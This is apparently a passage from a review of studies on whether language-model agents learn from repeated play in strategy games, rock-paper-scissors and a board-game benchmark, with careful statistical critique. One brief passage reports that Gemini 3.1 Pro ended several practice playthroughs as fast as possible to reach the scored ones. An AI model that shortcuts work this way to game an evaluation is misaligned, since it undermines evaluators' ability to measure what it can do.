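The games probably did contribute something, though. Haiku's handbook includes advice to start a barracks between ticks 17 and 21 because starts between ticks 29 and 51 had repeatedly failed. That would be hard to work out from the rules.

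### The practice opponent shapes the lesson

In another experiment, each student practised against either one script or all four. Artiles and colleagues then tested the handbooks against eight language models on five maps, four of which were new to the student. The table shows wins out of 80.

| Practice opponent | Luna, generation 3 | Luna, generation 6 | Haiku, generation 3 | Haiku, generation 6 |
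|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 58 | 63 | 20 | 28 |
| Rush | 63 | 44 | 24 | 8 |
| All four scripts | 50 | 50 | 22 | 20 |
| Economy | 32 | 23 | 12 | 24 |
| Random | 34 | 19 | 11 | 4 |

The Defensive script builds only soldiers, so Luna settled on marauders in its handbook, which beat them. With that handbook, Luna won 79% of its panel games. The Economy script builds only marauders, so practice against it led Luna to build strikers. Luna lost its first four practice games against Economy and won the next 20, but then won only 29% of its panel games. The other models rarely built the marauders that strikers are good against, and 83% of the hits by Luna's basic units were in unfavourable match-ups.

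Luna would probably have done about as well without the Economy handbook. In ten tournament games against each opponent without it, Luna won none against Gemini 3.7 Flash, three against Gemini 3.1 Pro, four against GPT-5.6 Terra and all ten against Haiku. Adding its 15% win rate against Sonnet and 0% against Sol, and assuming no wins against Opus and five against its own copy, gives about 24 wins out of 80, compared with 23 with the handbook. An agent can therefore master its practice opponent without improving against others.

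The Rush results show what can happen when practice becomes too easy. From the second generation, Luna won every practice game, so the teacher saw no defeats, and nothing in those games showed that the advice was getting worse. The recommended limit on workers rose from eight or nine to more than 20, and Luna's panel wins fell from 63 to 44.

The choice of script mattered less for Haiku, which won 28 panel games after practising against Defensive and 24 after practising against Economy. Each student had only one training run per condition, and scores changed by up to 19 wins between generations 3 and 6, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between Luna's 63 and 23 wins is more convincing because the armies Luna built explain the difference.

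The marauder plan may also have transferred because it was strong in general. Astra won all 93 of the tournament games in which it opened with marauders and kept up the pressure. Practice against Defensive may have led Luna to one of the best openings in the game, rather than to a way of countering particular opponents. The developers have since changed the strength of the units, so the old handbooks could now be used to test how far this lesson depends on the rules.

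### Can the ability to adapt be handed over?

Artiles and colleagues conclude that written advice can give a weak model a good plan, but not the ability to change that plan when an opponent counters it. They cite the games against Opus, in which Haiku began with its usual marauder plan and had no effective response when Opus broke up the attack.

This explanation fits the games, but so does the simpler one that Opus is a much stronger player than Sonnet or Sol. Haiku might also have lost to an equally strong opponent that never changed its plan, but the experiment did not include one.

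The practice games also offered few chances to learn about adapting. Three of the four scripts always respond to the same situation in the same way, so a handbook based on those games could hardly explain what to do when an opponent works out the student's plan and changes its own. The teacher never read the records of the student's losses to Opus, so the experiment does not show whether better practice would have helped.

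Written advice can also include rules for adapting to an opponent. Luna's handbook from the main experiment recommended marauders against soldiers, strikers against marauders and soldiers against strikers. Luna followed it and answered Opus's marauders with strikers, but rarely won. In the panel, Luna won six of 20 games against Opus using the two handbooks from practice against Defensive, even though those handbooks set out a much more fixed plan. Twenty games are too few to rank the handbooks, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Luna lost mainly because it couldn't adapt.

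Handbooks written after practice against scripted opponents helped two weak models beat mid-ranked opponents, but even with the handbooks, the models only occasionally beat one of the strongest.

### Who did the learning?

Haiku generated the practice games and followed the advice, but Sol drew the lessons from those games. Haiku started each game with no memory except the handbook. If the agent is Haiku plus its scaffold, including the teacher, the agent learned. The experiment does not show that Haiku could learn the same lessons by itself.

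Haiku with the handbook won about half of its games against Sol without one, so the teacher did more than pass on its normal way of playing. Reading 48 complete games with a coding agent's tools is a different task from choosing orders during a game, and Sol may simply be better at analysing finished games than at playing.

Two further comparisons would clarify the student's role. Haiku could write a handbook from the same 48 games, which would show how much the stronger teacher mattered. Sol could write Haiku a handbook from another model's games, which would show whether Haiku's own mistakes were useful.

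### Rewriting a program between rounds

In some tests, the same model does both the analysis and the revision, but it writes a program to play the game instead of choosing the moves itself. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight models competed this way in six games, including poker and a tank battle. In each round, a model had up to 30 steps to edit its program before the programs played each other, and it then received the match logs. The only other information it kept from earlier rounds was what it had saved in its files.

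Each pair of models played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in every game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5's win rate rose over the rounds and GPT-5's fell. This does not show whether either model's programs got better, because their opponents were changing too.

Yang and colleagues also found that models rarely recovered from losses. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but fewer than a third of those that followed a loss and fewer than 15% of those that followed five losses in a row. The researchers take this as a sign that models struggle to reconsider a failed strategy.

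But the low win rate after losses is weak evidence about learning, because a program that never changed could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose it wins 90% of rounds against three quarters of its opponents and 10% against the rest. It wins 70% of rounds overall, but only 30% after a loss, because most of its losses come against the stronger opponents. After five losses in a row, its chance of winning is about 10%.

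Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each edit the models made between rounds had a basis in the logs or in the model's own tests, and checked a sample of its judgements by hand. Every model except the two Claude Sonnets made edits without such a basis in more than 65% of rounds. In BattleSnake, a game of survival on a grid, Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported reasons for its defeats in 46% of rounds, sometimes after reading only the first lines of a log. It was the only model to test its changes in more than half of all rounds.

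### Playing old versions against new ones

A better way to measure improvement is to keep every version of a program and have the versions play one another. *LLM Skirmish* (2026) does this for a strategy game. In each tournament, each of five models wrote a new script in every one of five rounds. All 125 scripts from five tournaments then played one another in 7,750 simulated matches.

For four of the five models, scripts from the fifth round did better than those from the first, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most. Gemini 3 Pro's first scripts won 70% of their matches, the best result of any model, but its later ones won only 15%. It had loaded the most match results into its prompt before writing, which may have hurt its work.

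Fu built a similar measure into CATArena, which has four competitive games: Gomoku (five in a row), poker, chess and bridge. After each round, the agents received the match logs, the rankings and their rivals' code. The score G(n) is the average win rate of an agent's round n program against all the other programs from every round. The measure of improvement is the slope of the straight line that best fits these scores. With four rounds, it is

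slope = [−1.5G(1) − 0.5G(2) + 0.5G(3) + 1.5G(4)] / 5

For example, scores of 40%, 55%, 45% and 60% give a slope of five percentage points per round. The table counts the published slopes by direction. Six agents with a basic scaffold formed one group. The best of them also played in a second group with four commercial coding agents, so each game has 11 entries.

| Game | Improved | Got worse | No change |
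|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Poker | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Bridge | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Chess | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Reading logs and rivals' code did not reliably lead to better programs, and in chess most programs got worse. A negative slope can come from programs that fail to run as well as from worse strategy, since both lower the score.

Fu found only a weak relationship between initial skill and improvement, which supports measuring them separately. But each improvement slope comes from a single run of four programs. An agent whose first program is unusually good by luck will tend to get worse, and one whose first program is unusually bad by luck will tend to improve, even if neither learns anything. In Gomoku, Qwen3 won 85% of its first-round matches, and its win rate then fell by about 20 percentage points per round, while Gemini's started at 25% and rose by about 16 points per round. Repeated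 runs would show how much of this was due to luck.

Neither benchmark included a control in which models revised their programs without seeing any results. This control is important because a second attempt might be better than the first even without feedback.

### Practising against more than one opponent

Better scores in CATArena or LLM Skirmish may also depend on facing familiar rivals, because the test opponents are other programs from the same tournaments. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a separate set of opponents to measure transfer in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A language model proposed changes to a program, and a selection procedure kept the versions that performed best.

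Programs developed against a single opponent each beat only about 28% of 294 programs written by people, although for 283 of the 294, at least one of them won or drew. Kumar and colleagues then developed each new program against all of its predecessors. Over many rounds, the new programs did better against the human-written ones, which they had not faced before. The model did not read match logs here, so the result tells us more about the choice of opponents than about learning from experience.

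Training a model's weights raises the same issue. In *MARSHAL* (2025), models trained against fixed expert opponents did much worse on games outside their training than on games they had practised. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes card-playing agents that mostly trained against earlier copies of themselves. The group that trained more often against fixed opponents did best against four outside players, including two language models, but came near the bottom when the trained agents played one another. The choice of test opponents can therefore change which training method looks best.

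Newer models are much better at writing game programs. In CodeClash, Sonnet 4.5 lost every round to a program by a human expert. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 12 games from a programming contest at Tsinghua University, against 1,920 programs from past contests. Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in six of the games.

The models could play 128 matches against opponents they chose and test their programs against the full field 16 times. In a game about mining gold, GLM-5.3 rose from 41st place to second. It stopped sending several miners to the same mine, where the extra ones added nothing, and then concentrated its upgrades on two heroes. Other changes made its program much worse, but it went back to its best version each time.

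The choice of practice opponents affected GLM-5.3's progress. In three games, practising only against the four best programs gave the worst results. Gradually stronger opponents worked best in two of the games, and letting the model choose its opponents worked best in the third. Very strong opponents may give a learner too little to learn from, as may opponents that have become too easy, like the Rush script for Luna.

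GLM-5.3 also improved by reading matches between other players. In one game, this helped more than studying its own matches, taking it to 15th place rather than 26th. Studying its own matches worked better in another game, where it finished fifth rather than 19th.

These rankings do not measure transfer to new opponents, because the models received results against the whole field while revising their programs. Reserving some of the 1,920 programs for the final test would show how much of the improvement carries over.

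## Can a model work out a particular opponent's habits and exploit them?

The most successful TextCraft handbooks contained a plan that worked against many opponents, but other lessons are useful against only one opponent. If a poker player folds to every large bet, anyone who notices can profit by bluffing, but the same bluffs may lose money against the next player. To exploit a habit like this, an agent has to recognise it, choose the right counter and notice if it changes.

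The simplest tests use games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which both players choose at the same time and then see the result. Each round is a complete game, so a series of rounds is like a series of very short episodes.

### Playing safe and exploiting a weakness

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability will average 0 against any opponent. This is the game's equilibrium strategy, meaning that if both players use it, neither can do better by changing. No opponent can exploit it, so a player who uses it doesn't need to learn anything about the opponent.

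A best response is the strategy that scores the most on average against a particular opponent. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always play paper.

| Reply | Rounds won | Rounds lost | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
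| Always scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 33% | 33% | 0 |

Always playing paper is the best response, but it is risky. An opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives standard definitions of the benefit and risk of exploiting an opponent. The best-response gain is the most a player can earn against a given opponent, minus what equilibrium play guarantees. Here it is 0.25 points per round. A strategy's exploitability is the amount an ideal adversary could win from it beyond the equilibrium result. It is 1 point per round for always playing paper and 0 for equilibrium play.

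Adapting to an opponent can raise an agent's score only if the best-response gain is above zero. Against an equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors, every strategy averages 0, so an agent that had studied a thousand rounds would score the same on average as one that ignored them. In poker, an equilibrium player wins money from bad play, so an agent could improve by making fewer mistakes. But it would gain nothing from learning its opponent's habits, because equilibrium play already does as well as possible against that opponent.

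A player can also compromise by assuming that the opponent follows the suspected habit with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. The best strategy under that assumption is called a restricted Nash response. In the example above, it is the same as equilibrium play until p exceeds two thirds, because up to that point the opponent's free choices can cancel out its extra rocks. A cautious agent may therefore see the habit and still have good reason not to act on it.

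The possible gain depends heavily on the opponent. In *StratFormer*, Caen (2026) trained a poker program that was not a language model to exploit opponents in a small, six-card version of the game. It won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play did, and up to 0.821 more against very flawed opponents. A test against opponents with few flaws could easily miss an agent's ability to adapt.

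Language models often have exploitable habits themselves. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Models trained to act as assistants were more predictable in some rounds, especially after a win or a draw, than models without that training were in any round.

### How many rounds does it take to recognise a habit?

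Each rock is 1.5 times as likely from the half-rock player as from a uniform one, because 1/2 divided by 1/3 is 1.5. Each paper or scissors is only 0.75 times as likely. After n rounds with r rocks, the evidence for the habit over uniform play is therefore

1.5ʳ × 0.75ⁿ⁻ʳ

to 1. With 25 rocks in 50 rounds, this comes to about 19 to 1, so it typically takes about 50 rounds to get 20-to-1 evidence.

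Luck makes a big difference, however. After 50 rounds, the evidence is stronger than 20 to 1 only about 44% of the time. About one time in ten, the opponent plays rock 20 times or fewer, and the evidence slightly favours uniform play. The chance of reaching 20 to 1 exceeds 80% only after about 100 rounds.

A player can start to benefit much sooner, because playing paper doesn't lower its average score if the opponent picks all three moves with equal probability. If the player always counters the opponent's most frequent move so far, then after ten rounds it will choose paper about 73% of the time and earn an average of about 0.15 points per round.

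Researchers who look only at the score need a longer test. Distinguishing an average score of 0.25 from 0 with 80% power takes about 170 rounds with experience and 170 without. The rounds spent learning also lower the average. A player who chooses at random for 50 rounds and then always plays paper will average 0.125 over 100 rounds, with a standard error of 0.08, and 0.21 over 300 rounds, with a standard error of 0.05. A few hundred rounds are therefore a sensible minimum for a habit of this strength.

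Stronger habits take fewer rounds to detect. If an opponent strictly alternates between two moves, five moves that fit the pattern are 32 times as likely under alternation as under coin flips. A ten-round test can be long enough to detect that habit but is far too short for the half-rock player.

Telling similar habits apart takes longer. In *Observer, Not Player* (2025), a language model watched two players and matched each to a strategy from a list. It correctly identified one as the half-rock player at rounds 60, 120, 180 and 200. At round 100, after counting 24 rocks, 17 papers and 9 scissors, it instead chose a strategy with half rock, a third paper and a sixth scissors. That choice was reasonable, because those counts are about 3.5 times as likely under that strategy as under the player's actual one. It takes about 100 rounds to get 20-to-1 evidence for one of these strategies over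 the other. But the mistake would not hurt someone playing against this player, because paper is the best response to both strategies.

More rounds do not always help if the opponent is learning too. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) used recorded matches between 21 people and a bot that tracked how they changed their moves to test four procedures for finding and confirming a winning strategy against the bot. For one target, a procedure with 80 further rounds succeeded in about 9% of replays. With 200 rounds available, only one procedure ever succeeded, in fewer than 2% of replays. Having more rounds available lengthened the initial search, which gave the bot more time to learn the strategy.

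### People and models against 15 bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on language models. It compared four models with 411 people from an earlier psychology experiment. Each match lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Seven bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. The other eight counted patterns in the opponent's play and countered the move they predicted. Each model played 20 matches against each bot.

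Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the fixed bots. They also approached their best win rate sooner, though people eventually reached a similar level. The hardest fixed bot chose its next move based on both the last result and how it had changed its move the time before. Everyone won about a third of rounds against it, the same as with random play. The open model gpt-oss-120b got worse as matches went on, perhaps because it could not make good use of a long history.

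The study did not test the models without the history, but the results against the four simplest bots show that the stronger models used it. Against these bots, a player who ignores earlier rounds cannot win more than a third of rounds on average, whatever mix of moves it uses. The stronger models won well over a third.

The comparison with people is less clear. The models received a complete written record before every move, whereas people saw the result of each round and had to remember earlier ones. People also knew that the bots' strategies were fixed, but the models were not told this. Giving people the same written record would show how much of the models' advantage came from better memory.

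Wang and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, to find simple programs that predicted each player's choices. The program for people tracked only how often the opponent had played each move. Gemini's program tracked which move tended to follow which, and GPT-5.1's took the opponent's previous two moves into account. The researchers suggest that these differences explain the models' higher win rates. This is plausible, but a program can predict a model's choices without working the way the model does.

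The three stronger models won slightly more than a third of rounds against the two hardest adaptive bots. People and gpt-oss-120b won less than a third, so they would have done better by choosing at random.

### Predicting a move and acting on the prediction

An agent may know what its opponent will do and still choose the wrong reply. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found this in GPT-4, now a very old model. They used the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which two players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 earned 10 points when both players chose its favourite and 7 when both chose the other option.

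GPT-4 played ten rounds with a script that alternated between the two options. It chose its own preferred option every time and scored 50 points, but it would have scored 85 by matching the script's moves. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the script's next move, it was correct from round 5 onward. When they asked it to predict as an outside observer of the same game, it was correct from round 3.

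Requiring GPT-4 to make a prediction before each choice solved much of the problem, and it began alternating in round 6. If it had chosen its favourite option until then, it would have finished with 71 points. GPT-4 normally had to answer with a single option and no reasoning, so the result may reflect that format more than its understanding of the opponent.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured the gap between what three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b) encode about an opponent and how they play. The models played games with two options and random payoffs against opponents who chose each option with a fixed probability. The researchers trained simple statistical tools called probes to estimate that probability from a model's internal activity. In about 95% of games, the best response to the estimate would have earned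 more than the model's own play.

Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed nearly all of the rest. This shortfall is more informative than the 95% figure, which does not measure how large the losses were. Even a model that chose the better option 99% of the time would earn slightly less than one that always chose it.

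Some of this shortfall is unrelated to understanding the opponent. If the payoffs are independent, then in half of all games one option is better whatever the opponent does. In an example from the paper, option B always pays more than option A, yet the player chose A in at least two of the first eight rounds. Llama also favoured whichever option was labelled A, even when the researchers listed it second.

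Newer models do better. GPT-5.4 mini could have earned more by acting on its own stated prediction in 8.5% of two-option games and 28.1% of three-option games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, mostly avoided the bias towards one letter.

Stating the prediction does not always help, however. When Sobotka and colleagues put the probes' estimates in the open models' prompts, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 only had to copy the move it predicted. In games with random payoffs, a model also has to work out which option is worth more on average, so it can predict well and still choose badly.

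### Poker and hidden roles

Poker on Game Arena seems well suited to testing whether models exploit one another's habits, because each model can see all earlier hands in the current 100-hand block. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told the models to use equilibrium play by default and deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies.

The models had different habits. When the opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded 44% of the time from the big blind, while GPT-5 mini folded 21% of the time. It takes about 22 such decisions to tell these rates apart with 20-to-1 evidence. Since players alternate seats, that means roughly 50 hands, or half the block, even if the opponent raises almost every time.

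The results still do not show whether the models adapted. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, but it could have done so with a fixed style that exploited GPT-5 mini's mistakes. In every match in the main results, the models could see earlier hands. Matches without that history would provide a control, as they did in Continual Learning Bench's poker task, where experience helped some systems and hurt others. Comparing early and late hands in each block would also help.

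Sobotka and colleagues used The Chameleon, a social-deduction game in which everyone except one player knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the group then votes on who does not know the word. As the clues accumulated, the open models' estimates of who was bluffing became less consistent with the evidence. By the third turn, the correlation between their changes of opinion and the ideal changes was less than half its initial value.

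This tests whether an agent can read clues within one game. To test whether it learns a particular player's habits, researchers would have to keep the same identifiable players together for many games and change their roles. The agent could then learn, for example, that one player gives vaguer clues when bluffing. A control group could play the same number of games with the players' names shuffled each time, so that agents gain general experience of the game but can't track individuals from one game to the next.

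Any such test would also have to account for roles. In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others, including a Seer who has private information, have to find them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate a model's strength in each role separately, using about 31,000 games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did particularly badly as the Seer. A model could therefore seem to have learned just because it was the Seer less often in later games.

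### Opponents that change their habits

An agent that has learned an opponent's habit can lose by relying on it for too long. If the half-rock player switches after 50 rounds to playing scissors half the time and the other moves a quarter each, an agent that keeps playing paper will lose 0.25 points per round, while one that switches to rock will gain 0.25.

If the agent counters the most common move in the whole history, it will need about 50 more rounds to switch, because the old rocks will outnumber the new scissors until then. If it counts only the last 20 rounds, it will switch after about ten. But against an opponent who keeps playing rock half the time, an agent with this shorter memory will fail to choose paper, the best move, about 15% of the time.

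A good measure of recovery is the number of rounds until the agent's choices earn, say, 90% of the best-response gain against the new habit. Researchers have to average this over many matches, since a single round of rock-paper-scissors is mostly luck. They also need matches in which the opponent doesn't switch habits, to see how the agent's play would have changed anyway.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) changed the opponent's strategy midway through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round a player always scores higher by defecting. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the model's rate of cooperation dropped sharply, by about 20%, then slowly recovered. When the opponent began mixing cooperation and defection, the model's rate fluctuated by about 5%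 and gradually settled.

The study treats a return to the earlier level of cooperation as a sign of adaptation. But if the opponent now defects every time, the best response is to do the same, and a model that goes back to cooperating loses points. The number of rounds until the model's payoff recovers would be a better measure of learning.

Models may also react too weakly to late evidence. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each rock should multiply the odds in favour of the habit by 1.5, whether it comes in round 3 or round 300. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama's internal estimates changed by about the right amount at first but too little in later rounds. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed the same decline, but more slowly. The opponents in the study did not change habits, but an agent with this weakness would probably be slow to notice if one did.

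Telling the player that a change is coming may help. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), players learn at the start that they will face three opponents at rock-paper-scissors for 40 rounds each. This tests whether they can start again with a new opponent. A hidden switch is harder, because the player must also decide whether a few surprising moves reflect a real change or just luck.

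An opponent that keeps learning may have no stable habit to discover. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, store copies of opponents' past strategies and test each proposed change to an agent's strategy against them. The agent adopts the change only if the new strategy outperforms the current one by a set margin under the same conditions. In two environments, agents using this method ended closer to equilibrium and accepted far fewer changes than agents using a method like Reflexion. Being closer to equilibrium makes an agent harder to exploit, but not necessarily better at exploiting others.

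### Does the model react to the evidence or to a familiar story?

A model might play rock-paper-scissors or the Prisoner's Dilemma the way people usually write about the game, whatever its opponent does.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. This was the best response, because defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points and cooperating earned only 8. The result cannot show whether GPT-4 had understood this opponent or was unforgiving and would have defected against any opponent that had defected once.

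An opponent that repeats the player's last move would make a better test. If it began by cooperating, a player who always defected would earn 55 points over ten rounds under that study's payoffs, while one who cooperated until the last round and then defected would earn 82. A model that defects against the first opponent and cooperates with the second is responding to how they play.

When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3 and scored lower than it could have. The record of play was the same, so this change came entirely from the new description of the opponent.

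Renaming the moves is a simple way to check for such effects. In the published version of their study, Akata and colleagues tried several pairs of letters and expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. In every combination, GPT-4 still failed to coordinate with the alternating partner. It also generally failed to cooperate again in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with two exceptions when the payoffs were in coins.

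In other experiments, the names of the moves matter a lot. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) used matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. Before any training on the game, a model's chance of choosing heads was 71% with one pair of letters for heads and tails, and 30% with another. After a round in which both players had chosen heads, it was 78% with the first pair and 20% with the second. A researcher who used only one pair could easily think the model was responding to its opponent when it was favoring a letter.

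Changing the payoffs tests whether a model has worked out the strategy or remembered it. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) altered rock-paper-scissors so that the equilibrium became half paper and a quarter each of rock and scissors. A model that still plays each move a third of the time is using the equilibrium strategy for the ordinary game. Each pair of models in the paper's tournament played 50 rounds, just enough for a model's moves to typically favor one of these two strategies over the other by a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1.

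Examples can also lead a model to repeat a familiar solution. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), adding solved games to the prompt reduced a model's success at finding equilibria in new two-option games from 34% to 10%. The paper suggests the model copied the form of the examples instead of calculating the answer. Records of earlier games could have a similar effect if the payoffs later change.

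*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments reason about their opponents and do not just recall their training data. Its evidence is that many of the situations were new, different models had different styles, and their written explanations described opponents' patterns. The explanations are the most relevant evidence, but they are not enough, because models do not always act on what they write. GPT-4, for example, failed to act on its own predictions. The other two points are weaker, since a fixed rule can also work in new situations, and two models can have different styles even if neither takes its opponent's behavior into account.

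A more direct test would vary the opponent's history and the names of the moves separately. A model that sees 100 rounds against the half-rock player should play paper. If it sees the same rounds with rock and scissors swapped, it should play rock. It should also make the equivalent choices when the moves have unfamiliar names. If its choices depend more on the names than on the history, a high win rate against one opponent may only mean that the model's usual play happened to suit that opponent.

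## What have long runs of repeated play shown?

Rounds of rock-paper-scissors take seconds and offer little to learn beyond the opponent's habits, whereas a complex game can take a person dozens of attempts to master. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models can learn such a game from practice. The models play the card-based board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and keep notes as they go.

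The game has no opposing player. One player explores a wilderness, pursues missions and deals with creatures and obstacles. Learning is easier to measure without an opponent whose strategy might change, because advice that is sound in the first playthrough is still sound in the tenth. Scores are also comparable across models, since researchers do not have to keep the opposition equally strong. Luck still affects the results, because the cards come up in a different order each time. The test also cannot show whether an agent would learn to beat an opponent.

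Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign, takes an experienced person two to four hours, and offers up to 21 objectives, such as missions to complete and rewards to unlock. The agent gets the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but it has to discover the objectives itself. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well.

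### No improvement in 30 playthroughs

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* gave the first results on July 1, 2026. Agents played the game 10 or 30 times in a row, knowing that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count, so they could experiment in the rest. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not trend upward and stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had completed.

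The models had some skill at the game. The researchers guessed that new players would complete between zero and eight objectives on their first attempt, with most near the lower end, and that the models would beat many of them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started with higher scores.

The agents' main tactical weakness was handling fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the top of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A player who takes less fatigue therefore has more time to pursue objectives.

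| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |

These figures fit a simple formula for a 24-card deck, if the player also draws one card per round:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

An agent that learned to cut its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.05 would get nearly 12 rounds per day instead of eight. Epoch AI saw no such improvement in tactics, so the flat scores reflected play that had not improved, whereas a win rate can stay at zero even as play gets better.

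The agents also experimented very little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Sorting decks by background, specialty and role gives 32 types. An agent with 24 practice playthroughs could try most of them, but every model used a single type in at least half of its practice, and at least one model used only one type throughout. Newer models did not experiment more than older ones. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8.

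Sticking with one deck for a while is reasonable, because one playthrough is weak evidence of how good a deck is. But an agent that never changes decks cannot find out whether another would be better. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave up some of its practice by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the six playthroughs that counted.

An expert's strategy guide added only a few objectives to the models' scores. The institute later replaced it with one that recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to follow, and the new guide had a larger effect. Similarly, in TextCraft, a weak model did better with one definite plan than with broad advice. The first guide's small effect in July was therefore partly due to the guide itself, not only to the models' inability to use advice.

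The July result came from one to three runs per model, and Epoch AI called its estimates noisy. The run is the proper unit of replication, so these few runs were enough to rule out a rise to expert level but not a gain of one or two objectives.

### Four versions in three months

Epoch's researchers revised the benchmark three times that summer and autumn.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main features |
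|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 1 | One to three runs per model; average score over the last fifth of playthroughs |
| 2 | July 27 | At least ten runs; better of the last two playthroughs; a shortened-run control |
| 3 | August 11 | Two memory settings for every model, with the better result reported |
| 4 | September 22 | Five runs; one card banned; an optional team of agents; one memory setting per model |

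Taking the better of two scores raises results even if the model plays no better. If a model's scores vary with a standard deviation of two objectives, the better of two playthroughs will on average be about 1.1 objectives above its mean score. As Epoch AI points out, scores from the first version are therefore not comparable with later ones.

The shortened-run control was the most important addition. In a normal run, the agent has eight playthroughs for practice and then two that count. In a shortened run, it has only two, and the instructions tell it to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is

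learning score = better of playthroughs 9 and 10 in the full run − better of playthroughs 1 and 2 in the shortened run

averaged over several runs of each kind. This is close to the learning gain defined earlier, but the control does not start completely fresh, because the agent can take notes in its first playthrough and use them in its second.

The measure can therefore miss fast learning. Suppose an agent completes six objectives in its first playthrough and nine in every later one. Its better score is nine in both kinds of run, so its learning score is zero, even though one game of practice raised its score by half.

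Scoring an agent by the better of two playthroughs can also make bolder play look like learning. If practice leads an agent to take more risks, and the standard deviation of its scores rises from two objectives to four, the better of two scores will rise by about 1.1 objectives while the average stays the same. Reporting the average of the two playthroughs alongside the better score would reveal this.

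### How memory settings affect the score

A playthrough produces far too much text for a model to keep, so models compact their history several times per playthrough. Only their notes reliably carry specific information past a compaction. The researchers first compacted the history at 250,000 tokens, then raised the threshold to about 90% of each model's context window, and then tried both thresholds.

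| Model | Effect of the lower threshold, in percentage points | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

More room for history helped Fable 5 and hurt GPT-5.5. A long history may distract some models from what matters, or frequent compaction may push them to take better notes. We can't tell which from the scores alone. A setting unrelated to the game changed two models' scores by more than two objectives, as much as some models later gained from practice.

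A setting's effect on measured learning could be smaller or larger than its effect on the score. If the setting lowers scores equally in full and shortened runs, its effect cancels out of the learning score. But a full run has five times as many playthroughs, and therefore many more compactions, so there are more points at which a bad summary could lose or distort a lesson.

Since version 4, Epoch has run models with a threshold of 250,000 tokens, except the Fable series, which keeps the higher one. This is sensible when money is limited, but a new model from another family might also do better with a higher threshold.

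### The outside audit

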